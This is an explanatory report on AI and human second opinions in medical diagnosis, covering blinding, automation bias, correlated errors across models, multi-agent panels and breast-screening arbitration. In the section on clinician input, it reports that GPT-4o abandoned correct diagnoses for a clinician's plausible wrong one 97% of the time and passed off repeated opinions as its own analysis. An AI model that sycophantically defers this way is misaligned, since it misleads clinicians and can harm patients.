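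Seeing a more severe diagnosis nearly doubled the chance that participants would replace a correct first diagnosis with a more severe one. The diagnosis they saw always differed from their own, so it was always wrong when theirs had been right. In practice, a colleague's diagnosis will sometimes prevent a doctor's mistake, so this result doesn't prove that second opinions are worse overall when doctors see the first one. But the trial may understate how far doctors are swayed. AJMC's *Second opinions likely influenced by initial dermatopathology diagnosis* mentions that the participants were highly trained and knew they were being tested, which might have helped them ignore the earlier diagnosis.

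*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on accuracy. It compared single diagnoses of 100 skin biopsies with the combined diagnoses of three dermatopathologists, again taking the majority answer, or the middle one if all three differed. Single diagnoses matched the expert consensus in 65.3% of cases. Combined diagnoses matched it in 69.2% when the three worked independently and in 69.9% when they worked in sequence, each seeing the earlier opinions, so blinding made no real difference to accuracy.

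Blinding did make disagreement a better warning of error. When the combined diagnosis was wrong, the three dermatopathologists had disagreed on the category 81.0% of the time if they couldn't see earlier opinions, and 70.1% if they could. A hospital that orders further tests when its doctors disagree would therefore catch fewer errors if reviewers could see earlier opinions. Its doctors might also be too sure of the errors they missed, since the third dermatopathologist was more confident when both earlier opinions matched their own.

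### Blinding in breast screening

If the second reader of a mammogram can see that the first wants to recall the woman, they may agree to a recall they would otherwise have opposed. If the centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, nobody else reviews the case before she is called back.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres to examine whether seeing the first reader's decision sways the second. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader chose recall, the second agreed in an estimated 74.7% of cases if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader cleared the woman, the second chose recall in 2.3% of cases either way. A colleague's all-clear may have little influence because readers expect nearly every mammogram to be normal.

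This asymmetry suggests that when the AI suspects disease and the first clinician doesn't, showing the second clinician the first's all-clear might do little harm. But Cooper's second readers were looking at ordinary mammograms, most of them unremarkable, and might react differently to an all-clear on a case they knew was disputed.

After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. They found cancer at about the same rate either way, so a slightly higher share of the blinded recalls led to a cancer diagnosis (22.1% compared with 20.6%). Blinding may not fully explain the difference in recalls, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they gave their opinions first. Still, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference within the six centres that used both methods.

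Blinding had a different effect in a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, which Cooper and colleagues cite. Sensitivity was 83% when double reading was blinded and 76% when it was not, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Readers who work more independently raise more objections, and without arbitration nobody filters out the mistaken ones.

UK screening services differ in whether they show the second reader the first reader's decision. Of the English centres that Cooper and colleagues studied, 23 showed it, 14 hid it and six did both. The software lets the first reader hide their decision, in which case it displays only the word "Entered", but the second reader can reverse this choice. European guidelines once recommended blinding the second reader, but the version Cooper and colleagues describe recommends it only for research.

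Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, describe similar variety in five UK services used to evaluate Google's mammography AI. Four let the second reader see the first reader's decision and one hid it. Three, including the one that hid it, sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other two sent every case that either reader had flagged. Hiding the first decision probably matters less in those two, because arbitrators would review a mistaken recall even if the second reader went along with it.

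These differences complicate any comparison between AI and a human second reader. An AI that reads independently does not see the first reader's decision. If it replaces a human who could see it, the number of disputes may rise partly because the second reader is no longer copying the first.

### Seeing the AI's answer

Wrong advice from an AI can sway even experienced doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used standard categories to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

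| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice. The AI was not real, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Choosing the wrong category is also less serious than wrongly clearing a patient. But the experiment suggests that replacing a junior second clinician with a senior one would reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

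The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong advice also made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. According to the review, correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This figure presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

Timing may matter too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient, so they had little chance to settle on their own diagnosis first. The study found a possible sign that they relied on the AI too much.

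An AI can also change how readily clinicians suspect disease. Six weeks after Al-Bazzaz's radiologists had read the 758 mammograms unaided, they read them again with the AI's scores and marks. The AI's threshold for flagging a case suited ordinary screening, so it was much higher than theirs had been. With the AI, the two radiologists withdrew 168 of their earlier flags, 111 for healthy women and 57 for women with cancer, and added only six. After discussion, their sensitivity was 75% with AI and 81% without it, and their specificity was 86% with AI and 67% without it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided, and found 16 that they had missed.

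Some of these changes would have happened without the AI, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had no comparison group that reread the mammograms unaided. But random changes of mind are unlikely to have been so one-sided. The radiologists mostly gave way when they were unsure. Of the 168 flags they withdrew, 161 were on mammograms they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Many disputed cases are likely to be similarly uncertain.

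### Why the same bias can help one reader and harm a group

Giving way to an AI does harm only if the decision would otherwise have been better. Researchers studied this in a simulation based on 149,105 past screening examinations from the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each examination and a third settles disagreements. The simulated readers adopted the AI's answer in a fixed share of their disagreements with it, regardless of who was right.

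The AI alone had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for the average radiologist and 79.8% for the full system of two readers with arbitration. Specificity was about 96% for all three. Deferring to this AI therefore moves a radiologist working alone towards a more accurate reader, but moves a group of readers towards a less accurate one.

The simulation also replaced one of the two human readers with the AI. If the arbitrator was unaffected by the AI's answer, sensitivity rose to 82.3%. If the arbitrator always sided with the AI, the AI's answer stood whether or not the remaining reader agreed, and sensitivity fell to the AI's own 75.0%. Arbitrators could side with the AI because of its answer in roughly 30% of disputes before the arrangement detected fewer cancers than the existing system.

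The researchers chose how often their simulated readers gave way, so they calculated what automation bias would do without measuring how common it is. They also made the readers equally likely to give way in easy and hard cases. If real arbitrators give way mainly when they are unsure, as Al-Bazzaz's radiologists did, the loss could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the AI is better at those cases.

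### Adding a second opinion to the AI's

When the second clinician replies, the first clinician has both the AI's answer and a colleague's opinion to consider. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on how people combine the two. The participants were paid online crowd workers, not clinicians, and they judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

Each participant judged 20 reviews with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some participants also saw another worker's answer. Lu and colleagues measured *over-reliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants adopted, and *under-reliance*, the share of its right answers that they rejected.

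In the first experiment, with 428 people, always showing the other worker's answer reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When that worker usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. If the effects stayed the same size, showing the other worker's answer would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. Both effects were larger when the other worker usually disagreed with the AI.

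A further experiment, with 516 people, varied whether participants believed the extra opinion came from a person or another AI. This made no clear difference. Always showing an extra opinion again did not improve accuracy, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups that saw one.

Finally, Lu and colleagues let some of their 336 participants decide when to see the other worker's answer. Participants with this option still rejected more of the AI's right answers than those without it, and their over-reliance did not fall significantly. But only a little over a third of them ever used the option, so Lu and colleagues also compared those who used it with similar participants who never had it. When the other worker usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47% among those who used the option and 61% among those who never had it, with no significant rise in under-reliance. When the other worker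 usually disagreed with the AI, over-reliance also fell, but under-reliance rose.

This doesn't establish that clinicians should request second opinions only when they want them, because the encouraging result comes from an exploratory comparison of 31 pairs of people. Many participants also can't have read the reviews properly. In the first experiment, half of them finished all 20 reviews within 176 seconds, although each was at least 280 words long. A doctor who has examined a patient has much more information to weigh against an AI's answer or a colleague's. The finding most relevant to medicine is that participants trusted the AI less when someone contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. A second clinician who contradicts the AI and gives only a verdict could likewise reduce the first clinician's trust in it, even when it is right.

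### Ways to limit the influence

One remedy is for the second clinician to judge first and see the other opinions afterwards. The second radiologist opens the X-ray with both opinions hidden, records a diagnosis and a level of confidence, and locks both. The software then reveals the first radiologist's report and the AI's mark, and the second radiologist gives a final diagnosis. Most of the dermatopathologists in Kerr's study said they already do something similar as consultants, looking at the slides before they read the first opinion. But they read it before finalising their own diagnosis, so their independent judgement isn't recorded.

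Recording a diagnosis first doesn't stop people from changing it. The clinicians in the study of ear diseases had already made their own diagnoses but usually switched when the AI disagreed. Most of those switches were correct, so a hospital shouldn't try to prevent them all.

The hospital could also tell the second radiologist that one reading was "normal" and the other was "possible nodule, left lung", without saying which came from the AI. This should prevent them from siding with a colleague out of loyalty or with the AI because it seems objective. The hospital would need to put both readings in the same format, since a coloured mark with a score would reveal which reading was the AI's.

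Hiding the source withholds useful information if one side has a better record. In the running example, the AI is right in 61.4% of disputes, and a second clinician who can't decide from the image alone would do well to take that into account. Hiding the source might also make little difference. Lu's participants reacted similarly to an extra opinion whether they thought it came from a person or an AI, although doctors may care more about the source.

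The second clinician could also be shown reasons without verdicts. A second radiologist might read "check whether the line in the left lung continues past the edge of the lung" before learning whether anyone thinks the spot is a nodule. This directs them to evidence they can check. But many reasons reveal the verdict, and even a neutral request to check the left lung reveals that someone suspects a problem there. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also warns that an AI's explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. Research on large language models offers little guidance on which kinds of explanation are safest. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, most studies have assessed whether the models' diagnoses are correct and neglected how their explanations affect doctors.

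The hospital should record when second clinicians change their minds, whatever information it shows them. For each case, it would store the answer they gave before seeing the other opinions, their final answer and the reason for any change. Once it knew the outcomes, it could count how many changes corrected an error and how many introduced one. Asking clinicians whether the AI influences them can't replace these records, because the dermatopathologists who denied being influenced were swayed too.

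### Blinded first, then open

Blinding the second clinician keeps their judgement independent, but it also prevents the exchange of reasons for which Kempt and Nagel wanted a second clinician. Kerr and colleagues suggest a blinded review first, then a discussion if the two doctors disagree.

Kerr's proposal needs a change before it can work for disputes with AI. If the second radiologist, reading the X-ray blind, also reports it as normal, the two doctors would have nothing to discuss under the proposal, and neither might ever look closely at the spot the AI marked. In a disputed case, the second clinician should therefore always move on to the open stage and comment on the AI's finding, even if their blinded answer matches the first clinician's.

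The open stage can also make the second clinician less accurate. In the running example, a second clinician who is right in 85% of the 220 disputes gives 187 right answers and 33 wrong ones while blinded. Suppose that, after seeing the other opinions, they correct half of their wrong answers and abandon a tenth of their right ones. They gain about 16 correct answers and lose about 19, a net loss of about two. A clinician who is right in only 60% of disputes starts with 132 right answers and 88 wrong ones, and at the same rates would gain 44 and lose about 13.

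Let *a* be the second clinician's accuracy in disputes while blinded. The open stage improves their accuracy only if they are more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. A more accurate clinician must therefore be more selective about changing their mind. The threshold is 1.5 for the weaker clinician and almost 6 for the stronger one.

The two stages can only partly meet both aims. The blinded answer stays independent, and the hospital can use it to measure how good its second clinicians are and how often they share the first clinician's mistakes. The final answer benefits from other people's reasons but is again open to anchoring. A sensible safeguard is to let the second clinician change their answer only if they can name something in the case that they had missed or misread. For example, they could change it because they now see that the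 line continues past the lung, but not because the AI was confident.

Some real-world evidence comes from breast screening centres that already work roughly this way, blinding the second reader and then arbitrating disagreements. The English centres that did so recalled slightly fewer women and found about as many cancers. But someone else often makes the final decision, so the results don't show how well one clinician can judge a case blind and then reconsider it. A hospital could find this out from its own records of changed answers. If its second clinicians abandoned too many correct diagnoses, it could let their blinded answers stand unless another test supported the change.

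## When both clinicians rely on the same AI

Hiding the AI's mark from the second radiologist does little good if they can open the same program. Suppose the second radiologist opens it, sees the flagged spot in the left lung, and reports a possible nodule because the program flagged it. The record now shows two opinions for a nodule and one against, but both opinions for it come from the AI, so the first radiologist has learned nothing new about whether the AI is right.

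Suppose the second clinician adopts the AI's answer in a fraction *f* of disputes and judges the rest themselves. If the AI is correct in a fraction *q* of disputes, and the clinician's own judgment is correct in a fraction *a*, then the clinician's overall accuracy in disputes is *fq* + (1 − *f*)*a*. In the running example, *q* is 61.4% and *a* is 85%.

| Share of disputes in which the second clinician adopts the AI's answer | Their accuracy in disputes | Correct decisions per 1,000 cases | How often the AI is right when they back it |
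|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 952 | 90.0% |
| 25% | 79.1% | 939 | 79.5% |
| 50% | 73.2% | 926 | 71.9% |
| 100% | 61.4% | 900 | 61.4% |

In the bottom row, the hospital's score is the same as the AI's own, even though a second clinician has signed off. The last column shows how often the AI is right once the first clinician has learned that a colleague sides with it. The AI is right nine times out of ten if the colleague judged the case independently, but only 61.4% of the time if the colleague always copies the AI, which is the same as before the second opinion.

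A second clinician who copies the AI's answer half the time is right in 78% of the cases where they side with the first clinician against the AI. The figure is the same for one who never copies, because copying can only produce agreement with the AI. A hospital that suspects copying should therefore give less weight to a second clinician's agreement with the AI, but not to their disagreement.

Copying can make a weak second clinician slightly more accurate, but the hospital would still be paying for a check that it isn't getting.

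### The same tool on every screen

Two clinicians are most likely to consult the same AI when it is built into software they both use. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company OpenEvidence began letting any US hospital build its AI tool into the hospital's patient-record system for free. The tool answers doctors' questions from the medical literature.

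Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the tool's use by 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. More than half of US physicians use it regularly, according to a New York Times article quoted in Currier's *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). If physicians adopted it independently of one another, more than a quarter of random pairs would consist of two regular users. The share is probably higher among colleagues in the same hospital, though a regular user won't consult it about every case.

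Other surveys suggest that AI is now an ordinary part of a second clinician's work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. More than half of physicians in a Doximity survey used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). The two clinicians may also share a tool built by their own institution. Among 170 primary-care clinicians at the US Veterans Health Administration, 47.1% used its in-house chatbot and 37.1% used OpenEvidence, according to *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, though only 17.2% of those invited responded.

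Doctors often use OpenEvidence for questions outside their specialty, where they are least able to check its answers. A French-language article on the Harvard study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. It adds that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the study did not measure the accuracy of the answers or their effect on patients.

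Whether this use spoils a second opinion depends on which AI is in dispute. A second clinician who asks a chatbot about an X-ray program's disputed result is at least consulting a different system. But if the dispute is over a chatbot's treatment advice, a second clinician who puts the same question to the same chatbot is consulting the disputed AI again, even in a new conversation. The chatbot may word its answer differently or even change it, which is a useful sign of uncertainty, but it will usually repeat any mistake that comes from its training.

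### Different products, similar errors

Switching to another product may not help much, because different products can run on the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital therefore can't rely on the makers' names to judge how independent two products are.

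Even models with no such link tend to make the same mistakes. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As AI improves, models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

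The closest medical test is Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*. They gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics, and compared the answers with what had happened to the patients. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. With the same pass rates but independent failures, they would all have failed only about six. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice questions, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

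The researchers chose cases they expected AI to fail, so the systems' low pass rates don't apply to ordinary patients. They also didn't test doctors, who might have missed the same fracture. But disputed cases are also harder than average, so the overlap is relevant to second opinions.

Some shared errors come from a clue that misleads models in the same way. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), most of the large models diagnosed a cancer that had spread to the chest wall, because the case description mentioned a biopsy showing cancer. The question was about a separate lump, which was harmless dead fat. A hurried doctor could make the same mistake.

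Agreement between models can also look more independent than it is. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time, but on average only about 9% of the clinical concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Two models may take the same shortcut to a diagnosis and then justify it differently, and a second clinician might mistake the different justifications for independent reasoning.

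### How much correlated errors matter

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two AI systems are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the rate expected if the errors were independent, and the second term is the extra overlap. If both systems have the same error rate *p*, the second system repeats a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the first one's errors.

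Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The average correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false statements when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. Another type of classifier showed no improvement. Choosing a model from a different family helps little if that model makes more errors.

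The table applies these correlations to the running example, on the assumption that a second AI, also right 90% of the time, settles all 220 disputes and that its errors are unrelated to the first clinician's.

| Correlation between the two AIs' errors | Share of the first AI's errors that the second repeats | Correct decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 963 |
| 0.26 | 33% | 947 |
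| 0.36 | 42% | 940 |
| 1 | 100% | 900 |

Consulting a second AI with moderately correlated errors is still much better than following the first one, and almost as good as asking the independent human second clinician, who brought the total to 952. A second AI can therefore serve as a second opinion. On hard cases, however, both systems will be wrong more than 10% of the time, and their errors may be more correlated than in these tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those figures are based on the size of errors in probability forecasts, so they don't translate directly into yes-or-no diagnoses. Human clinicians aren't fully independent either, as the radiologists who missed the same cancers show.

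Asking many models and taking the majority answer doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

### What clinicians tell the AI

A clinician can also make an AI less independent by telling it what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published cases, using eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first diagnosed the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was instructed to do its own analysis.

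When an expert clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. Some of the improvement probably came from models copying the diagnosis from the list. The loss varied widely, from almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, to none for Gemini 3 Pro with more time to reason.

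Of the misleading next steps that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, the models also repeated an average of 32% in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced this to about 5%.

Arguing with the AI is an unreliable way to find out who is right. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it always switched. But it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, so the clinician could learn almost nothing from its agreement. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 were harder to mislead, switching from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one only 6% to 7% of the time, but they were also harder to correct, switching from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one only about 27% of the time.

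This is why pasting the first clinician's opinion into a chatbot undermines the check. Suppose that, in the running example, the AI repeats whatever opinion it sees in a third of cases and otherwise answers as it would have alone. Its disputes with the first clinician fall from 220 to about 147. Cases in which both the clinician and the AI are wrong rise from 15 to 60, so when they agree, the clinician is right 93% of the time rather than 98%. Nobody would notice this from the AI's answers, because the AI would present the repeated opinion as its own analysis.

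The same thing can happen if the second clinician asks a new chatbot, "The radiologist thinks this is normal but the AI suspects a nodule; who is right?" The chatbot's answer may depend on the wording. The clinician should instead give it the image, the patient's history and the test results, ask what it finds, and save the answer before mentioning either opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that conform easily. They also found that adding "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input prevented most of the lost diagnoses in three models, without removing the benefit of expert input.

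A misleading fact can also steer an AI, so leaving out opinions isn't a complete safeguard. In one ClinEdge case, the history was designed to conflict with the image. All seven systems chose the correct option, but three misread the image.

### Panels of AI agents

Some medical AI systems try to imitate a tumour board. Several copies of a language model play different specialists, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. Because the "specialists" may share one model and usually read one another's answers, their opinions may not be independent, even though a hospital might see the joint answer as a second opinion from a whole team.

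Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six multi-agent systems across 14,400 runs on medical questions. In 98.4% of the runs, the agents at some point repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 16.6%, the discussion included an unsupported observation. In 28.8%, the final answer gave undue weight to an agent's assigned role, such as cardiologist, although assigning a role doesn't give a model a specialist's training. In 5.1%, the majority suppressed a correct minority view. Discussion improved accuracy in some tests, but often lowered it when a single model already performed well alone.

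Another AI identified these failures, so the percentages are uncertain. Medical experts checked 400 of its judgements. They rejected 48 of the 200 in which it had reported a failure, and found six failures in the 200 in which it had reported none. The percentages may therefore be too high, but most of the failures it reported were real.

Telling an AI to be critical may not help either. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI answers agreed from the start on 55% to 59% of the questions in three medical tests, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Retrieving evidence against an answer and showing it to the AI overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

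### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A hospital could ask second clinicians to judge disputed cases without any AI. That works only if they can still judge cases well on their own, and regular use of AI might weaken their skills. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about such skill loss.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4% for the colonoscopies they performed without AI.

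AI may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group, and the mix of patients could have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had also risen, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors might have found fewer growths even without AI.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after losing it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant,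 but the trial was small enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant here, because a second clinician who sets AI aside for disputed cases will usually keep using it for the rest. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced.

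The evidence is too mixed to assume that second clinicians will lose their skills, and spotting growths during a procedure differs from settling a dispute. But a small loss would matter. If the second clinician's accuracy in disputes fell from 85% to 80%, the total in the running example would fall from 952 to 941, even if they never copied the AI. They might also copy it more often as they became less confident.

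### When a different AI is a useful check

A second AI is most likely to help if it examines the original evidence without seeing anyone's opinion and was built differently from the first. For a disputed mole, a program trained on images with biopsy results might make different mistakes from a chatbot trained mostly on text.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between different models can be a good check on their reasoning, sometimes better than a model trained to grade each step. This check fails when the models share a convention. In one problem, all four models gave the energy per mole when the correct answer was per gram.

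A second AI could look for shared errors in cases where the first clinician and the first AI agree, rather than settle disputes. In the running example, they agree in 780 cases and are both wrong in 15. If the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.26, the second AI would disagree with about ten of those 15 wrong answers and about 57 of the 765 right ones. A human would review about 67 cases to find ten errors, while a random sample of 67 would contain only one or two. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because when a clinician and an AI both get a case wrong, another AI may well get it wrong too. But even an AI whose errors are only partly independent could make these reviews much more efficient, and a human would still make the decision.

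### Testing for independence

A hospital can test whether two AIs make the same mistakes by running both on past cases with known outcomes. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 10 cases. If both are wrong in 33, the correlation between their errors is about 0.26. Chance is unlikely to explain 33 shared errors, but it could explain 14, and the hospital would need more than 1,000 cases to tell.

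The hospital should do this separately for patients with and without the disease, because when the disease is rare, cases that both AIs miss barely affect the overall figures. The cases should also be recent, since the developers of either AI may have trained it on older published cases. Cases that clinicians have disputed are the most informative.

A hospital can find some shared errors without knowing patients' outcomes by checking whether the AIs contradict themselves. It could ask each AI separately whether a nodule is larger than last year and whether it is smaller. If both AIs answer yes to both questions, each has given at least one wrong answer. In Gorbett's tests of models' written answers, this approach found 30% to 78% of shared errors, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't find errors when both AIs are consistently wrong in the same way.

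The hospital can also measure how often its second clinicians copy the AI. It could give them past disputes in which the AI was wrong and let them consult the AI in a randomly chosen half. If they back the wrong answer in a share *w*₀ of cases without the AI and *w*₁ with it, they copy the AI in a share (*w*₁ − *w*₀)/(1 − *w*₀) of cases. If those shares are 15% and 57.5%, they copy it half the time. The test should also include disputes in which the AI was right, both to keep the clinicians from learning to reject everything and because some may follow the AI mainly when its recommendation is well supported.

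Routine records can give an earlier warning that second clinicians are relying on the same AI. In the running example, an independent second clinician would back the AI in 58% of disputes, and one who copied it half the time would back it in 79%. A high figure could just mean that the AI is usually right, so the hospital would have to compare the figure with outcomes. It should also ask second clinicians to record which AI they consulted, when they did so and what they told it. Otherwise, the hospital can't tell an independent second opinion from a repeat of the AI's disputed recommendation.

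## What arbitrators did with AI disputes in breast screening

In the running example, an independent second clinician backs the AI in 58% of disputes. Arbitrators in breast screening have backed it much less often. When an AI system suspected cancer and the human readers didn't, arbitrators in Scotland, Hungary and Germany recalled between 3% and 17% of the women. That may be reasonable, because most AI warnings in screening are false alarms. Researchers have to follow the women for years to find out how many cancers arbitrators dismiss along with the false alarms, and a British study has done so.

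### Replacing the second reader at two London centres

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the records of 50,000 women who had attended two NHS screening centres in London, mostly in 2016. They knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. Google's AI system could not process 8.7% of the cases, for instance because of breast implants, and a few further exclusions left 45,602 women.

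The researchers compared two ways of reading the same women's mammograms. The human arm used the two original readers' recorded opinions. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other also sends cases that both readers want to recall. Under these rules, the human arm produced 3,449 arbitrations and the AI arm 5,283.

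Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated all 8,732 cases afresh. Here the first reader is the first clinician and the pair acts as the second. Each pair began with the woman's mammograms and any from her previous screening. They then saw the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The boxes came without scores, so the pair couldn't tell a strong warning from a marginal one. This is close to a blinded reading followed by an open one, except that nobody recorded what the pair thought before they saw the other opinions.

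Warren and colleagues had the same readers arbitrate the cases in both arms, rather than reusing the original arbitration decisions for the human arm. This took more effort but made the comparison fairer, because in both arms the readers worked outside their normal hours on old cases and their decisions affected no patient.

### What arbitration removed

The follow-up divides the cancers into those found at the original screening, interval cancers, and *next-round cancers*, which were found when the women returned about three years later. The table shows how many women at least one reader (human or AI) had flagged, and how many the arrangement would have recalled after arbitration. The counts are calculated from Warren and colleagues' percentages.

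| | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,600 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |

Arbitration removed most of the false alarms in the AI arm, raising specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%. This was slightly higher than in the human arm, even though the AI arm had started with about 1,400 more false alarms.

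Arbitration also removed most of the early detection. Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 124 women whose cancers the original screening missed, 73 more than the human arm. After arbitration, the difference was ten. Sensitivity in the AI arm fell from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for next-round cancers. Arbitrators also rejected the flags for such women in the human arm, but less often, in about three in five cases compared with three in four in the AI arm.

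The AI's benefit looks much larger when arbitration is left out. Kelly and colleagues evaluated the same AI at five NHS services and calculated that using it as the second reader would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20% if every cancer that either reader flagged were counted as detected. With real arbitrators, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, or about 3%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

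The first row of the table counts cancers found at the original screening. Humans found all 352 of these by definition, so the AI arm cannot do better than the human arm in this row. Any cancer that both original readers missed but the AI could have found appears in one of the next two rows. The comparison of total sensitivity (49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm) therefore starts with an advantage for the human arm, and the AI arm can gain on it only through cancers that nobody recalled at the time.

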